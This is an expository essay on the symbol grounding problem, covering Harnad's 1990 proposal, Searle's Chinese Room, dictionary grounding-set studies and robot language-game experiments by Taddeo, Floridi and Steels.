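# The symbol grounding problem and whether dynamical or active-perception accounts dissolve it

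## What symbols, meaning and dynamics are

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols can mean something to a system that handles them only by their shapes. The psychologist Stevan Harnad described the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), where he compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese.

The symbol grounding problem arises for any theory that treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols. Words on a page get their meaning from readers, but thoughts can hardly get theirs from a reader inside the head, because that reader's own thoughts would then need explaining. Some theorists have tried to derive symbols from the continuous activity of nerve cells. Others explain perception and action without symbols. Murray Shanahan, a robotics researcher, had robots infer which objects would explain their sensor data. Judging these answers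 requires some ideas from the theory of computation and the mathematics of change.

### Formal symbol systems

A formal symbol system is a set of arbitrary tokens and explicit rules for combining and changing them by their shapes alone. For example, a system could have two kinds of mark, a stroke and a hash, and one rule that says to erase any hash between strokes and close the gap. Under this rule, `||#|||` becomes `|||||`. Someone who has never learned to count can follow the rule correctly, because it only requires telling a stroke from a hash.

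The example fits at least two interpretations. In the one most readers will see, a row of *n* strokes stands for the number *n* and the hash for "plus", so the example reads 2 + 3 = 5. In the other, a row of *n* strokes stands for 2ⁿ and the hash for "times", so the same marks read 4 × 8 = 32. Every legal move is correct arithmetic under either interpretation. The shapes and the rules for changing them are the system's syntax, and what the marks stand for is its semantics. The University at Buffalo's *Syntax & Semantics of Formal Systems* describes an interpretation as a structure-preserving mapping from a syntactic domain to a semantic one. Both readings of the strokes are such mappings, so the syntax doesn't determine which of them is right.

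The choice of tokens is just as free. In *Semantic Engines* (1981), the philosopher John Haugeland compares formal systems to games such as peg solitaire, in which a player jumps pegs over one another on a cross-shaped board and removes each peg jumped over. He then describes a game that looks nothing like peg solitaire but is essentially the same. It uses two baskets and thirty-three dominoes, each marked with a letter and a numeral. Each domino corresponds to a hole in the board, and the basket it lies in corresponds to whether the hole has a peg. Jumping the peg at D2 over the one at D3 into the empty hole D4 amounts to moving each of the dominoes D2, D3 and D4 to the other basket. For Haugeland, whatever the tokens might mean lies outside the game, in algebra and logic as much as in peg solitaire.

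Harnad's definition requires a symbol system to contain its rules as strings of tokens. A thermostat that turns the furnace on below 70 degrees and off above it can be described as following a rule, but it contains no such string, so for Harnad it merely behaves in accordance with the rule. He also requires that tokens combine into composite strings, and that the whole system, not just one part of it, can be interpreted systematically. On this definition, a single state cannot be a symbol on its own.

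### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, made the boldest claim for symbol manipulation. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), they described a physical symbol system as a machine that holds physical patterns (symbols) joined into larger structures (expressions) and has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. They hypothesized that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant that any generally intelligent system will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and that any large enough symbol system can be organized to show general intelligence.

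Newell and Simon offered this as an empirical generalization, on a par with the germ theory of disease, and said they knew of no way to establish it by logic. They pointed to programs that could play games and solve puzzles, to computer models of how people solve problems, and to the lack of any equally specific rival theory. Paul and Patricia Churchland, themselves critics of the symbolic approach, described a theoretical reason for optimism in Scientific American (1990), which was that a standard computer with the right program, enough memory and enough time can compute any rule-governed function from inputs to outputs.

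Newell and Simon explained meaning in terms of designation. In their definition, an expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. They took the idea from list processing, a programming technique of 1956 in which one item in a computer's memory holds the address of another. Designation is clear inside a memory, but the addresses there lead to more symbols. Newell and Simon recall colleagues asking where the actual data were, and finding it strange that there were only symbols designating other symbol structures. A horse has no memory address, and the definition leaves open how a system gets access to a horse. Newell acknowledged a related gap in *Physical symbol systems* (1980), where he treated it as a further hypothesis that symbols in this sense include the ones people use every day.

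### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that running the right program is not enough to have a mind. He was responding most directly to the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In a typical story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program is then asked whether he ate the hamburger. Searle objected to the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands the story, which he called strong AI. He accepted the use of such programs as tools for studying the mind.

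Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back when he is given others, and he identifies them all by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the symbols he hands back "answers". The rules are so good that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's. Yet he understands no Chinese, and a computer running the same program has nothing more than he has.

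A decade later, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), Searle put the argument in the form of axioms, which come to this:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore a program by itself neither amounts to a mind nor suffices for one.

Searle uses the Chinese room to support the third premise. He needs the claim that no amount of correct symbol handling yields understanding, and the strokes and hashes support only the weaker claim that syntax leaves the interpretation open. His conclusion is narrower than people often take it to be. He denies that anything could think solely because it runs a program. He still thinks that machines can think, since brains are machines, and he leaves open whether something made of other materials could.

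Searle answered several objections in the original paper, including the systems reply, which holds that the man is only part of a larger system, including the rules and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands. Searle replied that the man could memorize everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Ned Block and David Cole objected that memorizing the rules would not make the man identical with the system. The result would be more like two persons in one head, one of whom knows nothing of what the other understands. Jack Copeland added that a part's failure to understand does not entail the whole's failure. These objections expose a gap in Searle's inference, but they give no positive reason to think that the system understands,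 and both sides rely on intuitions about a case very different from any that people have encountered.

The robot reply bears more directly on grounding. Its defenders would put the computer in a robot with a television camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causal links to the world. Searle remarks that they already concede that there is more to cognition than manipulating formal symbols. He then again imagines himself in the computer's place, this time inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and just has more symbols to match. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that a little man shuffling symbols is the wrong causal link, but that this doesn't show every causal link is wrong. That seems a fair point, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right links were.

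### Intrinsic meaning and borrowed meaning

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. A printed page is about horses only because people who read English interpret the shapes on it that way. Harnad describes this kind of meaning as parasitic on the meanings in our heads. Intrinsic meaning is meaning that a state has for the system itself, without an outside interpreter.

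A thermometer is a harder case than a page because its mercury rises with the temperature whether or not anyone interprets it. The numerals do depend on a human convention, since Celsius and Fahrenheit scales give different readings for the same column. But nothing in the thermometer uses the reading, as a nurse does when taking 39 degrees Celsius for a fever. A state can therefore be reliably linked to the world without meaning anything to the system that has it. Fred Dretske, a philosopher who explained meaning through links that carry information, came to require more than the link. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that genuine content depends on a history of natural selection or learning, which adding machines lack.

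Daniel Dennett rejects the distinction between intrinsic and borrowed meaning. In his view, all intentionality is derived, including that of people. Crediting something with beliefs is a useful way of predicting its behaviour, and no deeper fact decides whether it really has them. Searle argued against this line of thought in 1980, saying that if being mental depended only on the observer, an observer could count hurricanes as mental and people as nonmental. If Dennett is right, anyone who demands intrinsic meaning of a machine demands something that human beings do not have either.

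### State spaces and attractors

The philosopher David Chalmers parodied Searle's argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The parody relies on the difference between a written program and a running one. A running computer is a physical system whose voltages change over time, and a brain is also a changing physical system. Dynamical systems theory is the mathematics of such change.

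Its basic notion is the *state space*, the set of all states that a system can be in. Consider a ball rolling, with some friction, in a landscape of two valleys separated by a hill. Two numbers fix what it will do next: its position *x* and its velocity *v*. Each pair (*x*, *v*) is one state, and all the pairs together form a plane, which is the ball's state space. As the ball rolls, the point for its current state traces a path through that plane, called a *trajectory*. For a simple version, give the ball a mass of 1 and a potential energy of *V*(*x*) = *x*⁴/4 − *x*²/2, which puts the valley floors at *x* = −1 and *x* = 1 and the hilltop at *x* = 0. The motion then follows two equations, in which γ is a positive number for the strength of the friction:

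d*x*/d*t* = *v*

d*v*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³ − γ*v*

Friction drains the ball's energy, ½*v*² + *V*(*x*), at the rate γ*v*², so the ball ends up at rest somewhere flat. It could balance on the hilltop, but the slightest nudge would send it down. Suppose instead that it rests on the valley floor at *x* = 1, where its energy is −0.25, and is knocked toward the hill at a speed of 0.5. Its energy rises to −0.125. Crossing the hilltop requires an energy of at least 0, so the ball rolls partway up and settles back where it was. A state to which a system returns after small disturbances is an *attractor*, and this landscape has two, the valley floors. The starting states that lead to a given attractor make up its basin of attraction. An attractor may also be a whole set of states, such as the regular swing to which a pendulum clock returns after a light jolt.

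Attractors are interesting for a theory of symbols because they can turn continuous motion into one of two distinct outcomes. Engineers build one-bit memory cells this way, as circuits with two stable voltages. By Harnad's criteria, the two valleys are not yet two symbols, because they do not combine into composite strings under explicit rules, and which valley counts as 0 and which as 1 is up to whoever reads the device. Harnad makes a similar point about neural networks, which he regards as one kind of dynamical system. He argues that one can interpret their states one by one, but their patterns do not combine according to a syntax with a systematic meaning.

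### Solving, dissolving and bypassing the problem

A problem can be solved, dissolved or bypassed. Take the old question of what keeps the Earth from falling. Finding a pillar underneath it would have *solved* the problem by answering the question as posed. Physicists *dissolved* it by showing that the question rests on the mistaken assumption that one direction is "down" for the whole universe. A navigator *bypassed* it by bringing ships home without answering the question.

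Solving the symbol grounding problem means explaining how symbols that a system manipulates by shape come to have intrinsic meaning for it, without help from an interpreter. Dissolving the problem means identifying an assumption behind it and showing that the assumption is false. One candidate is the assumption that thinking consists in manipulating formal symbols. Another, if Dennett is right, is the assumption that there is any intrinsic meaning to explain. Bypassing the problem is much easier: an engineer does it by building a robot that crosses a crowded room without using symbols. To dissolve the problem, the engineer would also have to argue that human thought works without formal symbols, even where they seem hardest to do without, as in Harnad's examples of language, logic, mathematics and chess.

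## Harnad's problem and the solution he proposed

When Harnad wrote the 1990 paper, researchers disagreed over whether the mind manipulates symbols or works like a neural network. He thought each side had half of the answer. Symbols can combine into sentences and proofs, but they have no connection to the things they stand for. Neural networks have nothing like a grammar, but they can learn to recognize things, so Harnad proposed using a network to connect symbols to the world.

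### The question and the argument behind it

Harnad defines a symbol system as a set of arbitrary tokens, combined by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes, where the whole system can be interpreted systematically. The problem comes from the last requirement. Someone must be able to interpret the system as being about something, but its states need not mean anything to the system itself. Harnad asks how the interpretation could be made "intrinsic to the system" instead of depending on its readers. He poses this as a problem for theories of the mind, not for artificial intelligence in general, since an automated dictionary can do its job well without intrinsic meaning.

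Harnad gives two versions of his all-Chinese dictionary example. In the first, you have to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone, and every entry leads you to more characters you cannot read. Harnad calls this difficult but not hopeless, because cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages in much the same position. They already had a first language, knowledge of the world and some idea of what an ancient people would write about, so they had meanings to match to the unknown symbols.

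If you had to learn Chinese from the dictionary as your *first* language, you would have nothing to match the characters against, and Harnad thinks the task would be impossible. A purely symbolic mind would be in the same position. Harnad adds that access to all of Chinese literature would not help. Language models trained on text have since made that claim newly controversial.

The argument starts from the fact that tokens have arbitrary shapes. The word "horse" does not resemble a horse, so inspecting it does not reveal what it stands for. The rules operate only on shape, so applying them does not reveal this either. A definition relates a token to other tokens, which are just as arbitrary and whose own definitions lead to more tokens. If the tokens mean anything to the system, something other than tokens and rules must supply the meaning.

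Even if only one assignment of words to things fit all the interlocking definitions in a whole language, that would help only someone who could compare the definitions with the world, as the cryptologist does. A system that has only the definitions has nothing to compare them with. Harnad's argument seems sound to that extent. But it only places the source of meaning outside the *symbols*, and a system can have parts that are not symbols.

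Harnad agrees with Fodor that symbols need the right connection to the world, but he thinks that saying so leaves nearly all of the problem unexplained. Many symbolists imagined a self-contained reasoning module with a camera plugged into it. But picking out horses, for example, from the camera's images is a large part of what a theory of cognition has to explain.

### From sensory patterns to names

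Harnad builds his solution on two human abilities. To *discriminate* is to judge whether two inputs are the same or different, and how different they are. To *identify* is to give the same response, usually a name, to every member of a class. People can discriminate without identifying, as when they see that two animals differ without knowing what either is.

Harnad proposes that discrimination uses *iconic representations*, which are internal analog copies of the patterns that objects cast on the sense organs, such as the shapes a horse casts on the retina. To compare two horses, the system superimposes their icons and registers how much they differ, which doesn't require an observer inside the head. Harnad argues that the resemblance between icon and object is a physical fact, not a matter of interpretation, because it depends on how far one could reverse the transformation that produced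 the icon. But he says that an icon of a horse doesn't mean "horse", just as a camera's image of one doesn't.

Icons are not enough for identification, because there are too many horse icons and they shade into the icons of mules and donkeys. The system has to filter them, keeping only the features that reliably separate members of a category from the nonmembers it could confuse them with. Harnad calls the result a *categorical representation*. He thinks some are innate but people must learn most of them, since evolution could not have provided one for every category they would need.

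This filtering turns a continuum into separate classes. Harnad points to *categorical perception*, in which people tell two colours apart more easily when they fall on opposite sides of a colour boundary than when they differ by the same physical amount within one colour. Such boundaries would give names discrete categories to attach to.

The neural network is meant to find the features. It receives icons with feedback about their correct names and adjusts the weight of each feature until its answers are correct. In a toy example, each animal has two features, ears (+1 if long, −1 if short) and coat (+1 if brown, −1 if grey). The network multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "donkey" if the total is above 0 and "horse" otherwise. Both weights start at 0. After a mistake, the learning rule adds the animal's feature values to the weights if the animal was a donkey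 and subtracts them if it was a horse.

- A brown donkey gives a total of 0, so the network wrongly outputs "horse". The weights become 1 for ears and 1 for coat.
- A brown horse gives −1 + 1 = 0, and "horse" is correct.
- A grey donkey gives 1 − 1 = 0, so "horse" is wrong again. The weights become 2 for ears and 0 for coat.

From then on, every donkey scores 2 and every horse −2, because the network has discarded coat colour and kept the feature that separates the two kinds. If it is then shown mules, which have long ears, it will output "donkey" for them until it has another feature to use. Harnad accepts this limitation and treats a categorical representation as provisional, since it works only against the alternatives that the system has encountered so far.

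Critics had doubted that such features exist, arguing from Wittgenstein's remarks on the word "game" that the members of most categories share no common feature. Harnad replied that sensory categories must have some invariants, or people could not sort things as reliably as they do. But reliable sorting doesn't require a feature common to every member, since a weighted combination of features can separate horses from donkeys even if no one feature belongs to all horses. Such a combination is enough for the network. Harnad wrote in 1990 that the learning power of such networks remained to be tested, and networks trained on labelled photographs have since learned to sort animals like these.

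### The zebra

A name attached to a category is not yet a symbol in Harnad's sense. "Horse" is so far only a response that the system reliably makes when a horse is there. A stock of such responses is what Harnad calls an "inert taxonomy", because the names do not combine into statements. The last step is to string them together:

- "Horse" has its iconic and categorical representations, learned from experience.
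- "Stripes" has its own.
- "Zebra" = "horse" & "stripes".

Someone who has never seen a zebra but can recognize horses and stripes could identify one at first sight from the description "a horse with stripes". Harnad says that "zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". He thinks that all the other strings of a language could be grounded in this way, given enough grounded names and a few logical words such as "not", "and" and "all". He insists only that some names must be elementary, not that "horse" is one of them.

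Harnad's example of defining "zebra" as a horse with stripes works only if the horse detector accepts zebras. A detector trained to tell horses from donkeys by their ears might well reject a Grevy's zebra because its ears are large. A symbol defined by combining others therefore inherits the limits of their detectors as well as their grounding.

### What else constrains a grounded symbol

Nothing in the game of strokes and hashes settled what the marks meant. The interpretation of a grounded symbol such as "horse" is more constrained. Its shape is still arbitrary, so "cheval" would do as well, but anyone who read it as meaning "teapot" would find the system applying it to the wrong things. Harnad calls a system with grounded symbols a *dedicated* symbol system. It uses a symbol according to both the symbol's arbitrary shape and the non-arbitrary shapes of the icons and features that ground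 it.

Harnad proposes two tests for such a system. It must meet the definition of a symbol system, and it must be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. If it passes both, he says, its behaviour determines what the symbols mean, and that meaning is intrinsic to the system.

The two tests conflict because the definition requires manipulation based *purely* on the shapes of the tokens, and a dedicated system by design does not work that way. Harnad conceded the point in his reply to Searle's *The Failures of Computationalism* (1993), where he said it was unclear whether a grounded symbol system is still much of a symbol system in the formal sense. His proposal therefore replaces the purely formal system with one that is partly symbolic and partly not, and does not show how a purely formal system could acquire intrinsic meaning.

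Harnad has good reason to want the replacement. In a 2003 encyclopedia entry, he explains that a program does the same thing on any hardware that can run it, whereas picking out a referent depends on the physical system that does it. For example, a computer simulation of an eye doesn't detect light.

### How many words need grounding

The 1990 paper does not say how many elementary names a language needs. Harnad and colleagues in Montreal later worked this out for dictionaries. In *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues treat a dictionary as a graph, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define. A *grounding set* is a set of words from which a reader could learn all the others by looking up definitions. Their example is a dictionary of 15 words, in which five known words are enough:

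| Step | Words learned | Their definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | bad, light, not, or, thing | already known |
| 1 | dark; good | not light; not bad |
| 2 | color; eatable | dark or light; good |
| 3 | fruit; red; yellow | eatable thing; dark color; light color |
| 4 | apple; banana; tomato | red fruit; yellow fruit; red fruit |

A reader needs to know at least five words in advance, one from each of the dictionary's five separate loops. "Good" and "bad" define each other, as do "dark" and "light", while "not", "or" and "thing" each appear in their own definitions.

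Blondin Massé and colleagues proved that, in general, a set of words is a grounding set exactly when it contains at least one word from every loop. If a loop contains no known word, you can't learn any of its words, because the first one you learned would have a definition containing the word before it in the loop, which you would have had to learn earlier. Conversely, if every loop contains a known word, the unknown words form no loops among themselves, so at least one of them has a definition made up entirely of known words. You can learn that word and repeat the process until you know every word.

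Someone who knows none of the words in a complete dictionary cannot learn them from its definitions alone. Every word has a definition, so you can always trace back from a word to one that helps define it. In a finite dictionary you must eventually return to a word you have already visited, which makes Harnad's merry-go-round unavoidable.

Finding the *smallest* grounding set is hard. Mathematicians know it as the minimum feedback vertex set problem, and it is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. For four English dictionaries, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, began by removing every word that appears in no definition, and repeated this until no such word was left. They call what remains the *kernel*. They then gave each word *w* a variable *x_w*, equal to 1 if the word is in the set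 and 0 if not, and had an optimization program

minimize Σ *x_w*, subject to Σ *x_w* ≥ 1 over the words of each loop.

There are far too many loops to list, so they added these constraints only as the program needed them.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found | Share of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 | 1.5% |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 | 1.5% |
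| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 | 1.3% |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 | 1.5% |

The figures for the two larger dictionaries are only close to the minimum, even after several days of computing. To get all four figures, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues simplified the dictionaries by using only the first meaning of each word, treating definitions as unordered lists, and leaving out grammatical words such as "if" and "not". Each dictionary also has a huge number of smallest sets, so there is no single list of words that everyone must learn from experience. Eschrich and Liu (2024), in *Towards Cross-Linguistic Semantic Grounding using Dictionary Graph Analysis*, give this as a reason to compare languages by the number of groups of mutually defining words that depend on no word outside the group. They found between 29 and 134 such groups in five languages and 648 in a much smaller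 Mandarin dictionary. They regard the number as roughly stable for large dictionaries, but this seems too generous because the counts for the five languages differ more than fourfold.

If people ground some words in experience and learn the rest from definitions, the grounding words should be learned early and be concrete. The evidence supports early learning better than concreteness. In the studies of Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, the kernel's words tend to be more frequent and learned younger than the rest of the dictionary, although the differences are modest. But the central part of the kernel, 65 to 90 percent of it, is about as concrete as the words outside the kernel. Only the smaller groups around that part are more concrete. Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025), in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions of Abstract Meaning Representation Directed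 Graphs*, translated the definitions in eight dictionaries into graphs of concepts and then simplified the graphs. The concepts that remained were learned younger but were more abstract. With ordinary word graphs, they found no clear trend.

The 15-word dictionary suggests why. Its grounding set contains "or" and "thing", which nobody learns by looking at examples, while "red" and "yellow" are learned from definitions. The calculation finds the fewest words that break the loops, whether or not people could learn those words through their senses. It also counts a word as learned once its definition contains only known words, even if the definition is too vague to identify the right thing. For example, "apple" and "tomato" are both defined as "red fruit". The calculation therefore shows how few words could come from outside the dictionary, but not which ones do. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues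 say it is almost certainly false that people learn one such set from experience and everything else from definitions. They expect people to mix the two throughout their lives.

### Abstract words

Nobody can point at truth or a quark, so abstract words are an obvious test of the proposal. Harnad's group answers that some abstract words can be learned from examples, as when a child learns "good" from cases of "that's good" and "that's not good". The rest can be defined by combining words that are already grounded. Their best example is the "peekaboo-unicorn", a one-horned horse that vanishes without a trace whenever anyone tries to observe it with the senses or an instrument. No one could learn the word from experience, yet Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues consider its definition just as well grounded as that of "apple".

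This answers the worry that abstract words have no source of meaning, but it stretches the idea of grounding. In 2003 Harnad explained grounding as the capacity to pick out a referent. "Zebra" gets that capacity from its parts, whereas the definition of "peekaboo-unicorn" rules out ever detecting one. If "peekaboo-unicorn" is grounded all the same, grounding cannot always be the capacity to pick out a referent. One could say that the parts are grounded and the whole is merely understood through them, but then the account needs a theory of how the parts combine. "Horse" and "stripes" are easy to combine because a thing is a zebra if it passes both tests, but "vanishes whenever" does not combine with other words in this way.

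Function words, such as "if", raise a related difficulty. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad says that the grounding problem applies only to content words, such as "cat". Function words have no referents, only uses that formal rules can describe. That is plausible, but it means that rules alone account for what some words contribute to a sentence, whereas in the game of strokes and hashes the rules did not even settle whether the hash meant "plus" or "times".

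### Who chooses the categories

The network learns from feedback about the correct names, and someone or something has to provide it. If a trainer tells the network which animals are horses, the trainer has already used an understanding of "horse" to sort them. The meaning would then still seem to come from an outside interpreter, but at an earlier stage. This worry motivates the stricter demand, known as zero semantic commitment, that a solution presuppose no meanings at all.

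Harnad's group defines categorization in living things as doing the right thing with the right kind of thing, which an animal can do without names. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues imagine a starving person who finds edible mushrooms and poisonous toadstools that look very similar. The poison, rather than a teacher, corrects the person's mistakes. Language is valuable because someone who knows better can say that the striped grey ones are toadstools, so the listener doesn't have to find out by eating one.

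That seems a good answer for animals, whose categories matter to their survival. It is less convincing for a robot, because its designer decides what counts as a mistake. A robot with its own needs might escape this objection, but the 1990 paper does not require the robot to have them.

Even consequences do not fully determine what a category is. Harnad discusses an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which people name a shiny yellow metal "gold" and later discover that some of it is fool's gold. Harnad says that "gold" was still the right word for what they had been trying to pick out. But if a network responded to both, its responses would fit "gold" and "gold or fool's gold" equally well until someone corrected it. Saying that the network was trying to pick out gold would attribute an aim to it that its responses do not show.

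### Grounding, meaning and feeling

At the end of the 1990 paper, Harnad says that a system that passes both tests has intrinsic meaning, but that there is no guarantee the model has captured "subjective meaning". In 1993 he went further, writing that grounding "does not equal meaning" and solves no philosophical problems.

Searle challenged Harnad on this point, arguing that "grounding" is either another word for mental content, and so unnecessary, or something else, and so irrelevant. The second half of the argument does not follow, because grounding could be distinct from mental content and still be one of several requirements for meaning, as fuel is for fire.

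Harnad's reply to Searle takes roughly this line, which somewhat weakens his original proposal. He now says that only minds have meaningful states, and that this meaningfulness comes entirely from their subjective quality, such as what it is like to think that the cat is on the mat. Everything else has only borrowed meaning. He then asks whether a grounded robot's symbols might have just a "stronger" form of borrowed meaning, and he holds that neither logic nor experiment can decide. By 1993 he no longer held, as he had in 1990, that the right behaviour was enough to make meaning intrinsic.

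Harnad has kept to the later view. In the 2003 entry, grounding is necessary for meaning but perhaps not sufficient, since a robot could live among people for a lifetime, indistinguishable from them, and still feel nothing. In the 2024 paper, meaning consists partly of what a system can do, which includes grounding, and partly of what it feels like to mean something. In a discussion at Consciousness Online (2011), Harnad said it was unlikely that anything could pass the robotic test without really feeling, but that we will never be able to explain why that should be so or know for sure whether it is.

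Other philosophers have kept Harnad's 1990 question without his later claim that meaning also requires feeling. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish Harnad's problem from Searle's. They take Searle to be asking about understanding, and Harnad to be asking how a system's symbols can be meaningful whether or not the system understands anything. This fits the 1990 paper much better than Harnad's later work. On their reading, a robot that feels nothing could still have grounded symbols with intrinsic meaning, whereas on Harnad's later view its symbols could be grounded but would not mean anything to it.

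## What would count as grounding a symbol

People who say that a machine has grounded its symbols may mean that nobody gave the symbols their meanings, that the machine uses them successfully in the world, that they refer to things and can misrepresent them, or that it feels like something for the machine to mean something by them. A machine can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a claim to have solved the symbol grounding problem is hard to judge without knowing which test it relies on.

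### Starting from no meanings at all

The philosophers Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), proposed the strictest test, which they call the zero semantic commitment condition:

- The machine may not start with any semantic resources.
- Nobody who already has meanings may load them into the machine from outside.
- The machine may have other resources of its own, such as sensors, motors and learning algorithms, as long as these are not semantic.

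They think the two bans follow from Harnad's demand that meaning be intrinsic to the system. If a machine starts with some borrowed meanings, an account of how it works assumes what it should explain.

Taddeo and Floridi applied the condition to eight proposals and found that none met it. Harnad's neural network breaks it because a trainer selects the examples and corrects the network's names for them. Other networks group examples without being given names, but Taddeo and Floridi object that designers build in biases toward certain features and that a person has to check whether the groups make sense. These objections are weaker, because checking the groups tells the person something about the network but doesn't change it, and a built-in sensitivity to edges seems no more semantic than a camera lens, which the condition allows.

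Taddeo and Floridi also rejected CLARION, a program by the cognitive scientist Ron Sun that learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The programmer decides what earns a reward, so the program's goals come from outside. Sun had suggested that such capacities could evolve instead. They answered that in artificial evolution the programmer still chooses the environment and the formula that decides which agents survive.

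Two years later, Taddeo and Floridi, in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, described a robot that they believe does meet the condition. They start from the idea that a symbol's first meaning is the internal state that the robot enters when it acts. Their robot, FOTOC, moves around a laboratory and consists of two connected machines:

1. Machine 1 deals with the surroundings. Whenever it performs an action, such as turning left by 32 degrees, it enters a particular internal state.
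2. Machine 2 reads that state, but less finely, so it registers only a left turn.
3. Machine 2 takes an unused symbol from its stock, pairs it with the state it has read, and stores the pair.
4. When Machine 2 later reads a state that it cannot tell apart from a stored one, it uses the stored symbol again.

If *e* is the robot's interaction with its environment, Machine 1's state is *f*(*e*) and the symbol is *g*(*f*(*e*)). This mapping doesn't depend on anyone interpreting the symbol or on the robot's purposes, since the pairing would be the same if the robot had turned left at random or by mistake.

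The robot still has to learn to reuse its symbols consistently (step 4). For this, Taddeo and Floridi rely on Hebb's rule, by which connections grow stronger the more often they are active, and on simulated evolution. They imagine an environment with regions where robots that form stable pairings get more energy, and so survive and reproduce. Later, robots name their internal states to one another while predators are nearby, and those that respond to a name with the right action are more likely to survive.

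Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that this proposal fails its own test. Anything that uses a symbol can use it rightly or wrongly, and Müller thinks this requires goals. If FOTOC has goals, it has the kind of built-in or external standard of success that Taddeo and Floridi disqualified rival proposals for having. If it has no goals, it is like a sunflower turning toward the light, which they agree involves no meaning.

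The simulated evolution supports Müller's charge. Taddeo and Floridi say it needs no supervisor, because each robot succeeds or fails in its own surroundings rather than by a central formula. But someone still has to decide that certain regions will reward stable pairings, which is much like choosing a fitness formula, as they objected to in Sun's case. Animals escape this objection because nature has no programmer, but they inherit the results of evolution, and the condition also rules out innate semantic resources. A baby born with even one meaningful state would therefore not count as having solved the problem either.

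The condition may still be possible to meet. Müller says that goals are necessary for meaning but not sufficient, and that plants and protozoa have goals without having semantics. If so, a machine could start with goals but no meanings, which the wording of the condition permits. The condition becomes impossible to meet only if goals count as semantic resources, as they do when Taddeo and Floridi assess other people's proposals.

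A more serious problem is that FOTOC cannot be wrong, because its symbol means whichever state Machine 2 paired it with. If a faulty motor produced the "left turn" state while the robot stood still, the symbol would still correctly name that state. Like a thermometer, FOTOC has states that are linked to something but need not mean anything to FOTOC itself.

### Robots that invent their own words

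In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (2008), the roboticist Luc Steels says experiments have already solved the problem. He first separates two things people call symbols. *C-symbols* are the symbols of computer science, such as the memory addresses used in list processing. *M-symbols* are meaning-oriented symbols such as words, which people connect by convention to concepts and objects. Steels argues that critics of artificial intelligence often see c-symbols in a program and assume that its authors are making claims about m-symbols.

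For Steels, an m-symbol is grounded if there is a method, such as a classifier working on camera images, for deciding whether its concept fits an object. Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s, met this criterion, since it could carry out a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. But Shakey's programmers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" should mean, so Steels accepts that the semantics came from them. He says the same of robots that learn words from examples, because people choose the examples and supply the language. He therefore also requires machines to develop their own concepts and words, which brings his view quite close to Taddeo and Floridi's.

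Steels's group tested this with a colour guessing game. Humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall walked up to a table of colour samples. They began with no colour categories and no words, and each game went as follows:

1. One robot, picked at random, acts as speaker and chooses a sample without revealing it.
2. The speaker looks for a category that fits this sample and none of the others. It says its word for that category, or makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado".
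3. The hearer looks up the word, checks which sample its own category for the word fits, and points.
4. If the hearer points to the right sample, both robots raise the score of the pairing between word and category that they used and lower the scores of competing pairings. If not, they lower the score of the pairing that failed.

Each category consists of a typical colour, or prototype, and a region around it. To simplify, suppose that colours lie on a scale from 0 to 100 and the samples are at 10, 30 and 80. The speaker has chosen the one at 10. Its only category covers 5 to 35, which also includes the sample at 30, so the speaker cannot single out its choice. The speaker therefore adds a prototype at 10 and, over later games, narrows the region around it until 30 falls outside.

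Steels reports that a population of 20 agents reached almost total success, well above chance. Successful words got higher scores, so the agents used them more, which raised the scores further until everyone had the same vocabulary. The agents' colour categories also became more alike. Agents that only practised telling colours apart, without naming them, could do this too, but their categories varied much more. Nobody had given the agents a category for red or a word for it, so the game explains how a group could come to share words for what its members sense.

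Müller is not persuaded, and asks for whom the robots' success is a success, since the programmers defined it and chose the settings that produce it. He also borrows Searle's comparison with a model of lactation, which does not produce milk. Steels's colleague Friedemann Pulvermüller similarly asked, in the discussion printed with the 2008 chapter, what the agents gain by aligning their words. Steels replied that without alignment they would fail to communicate. That is true, but a failed game does nothing to these robots except change some scores.

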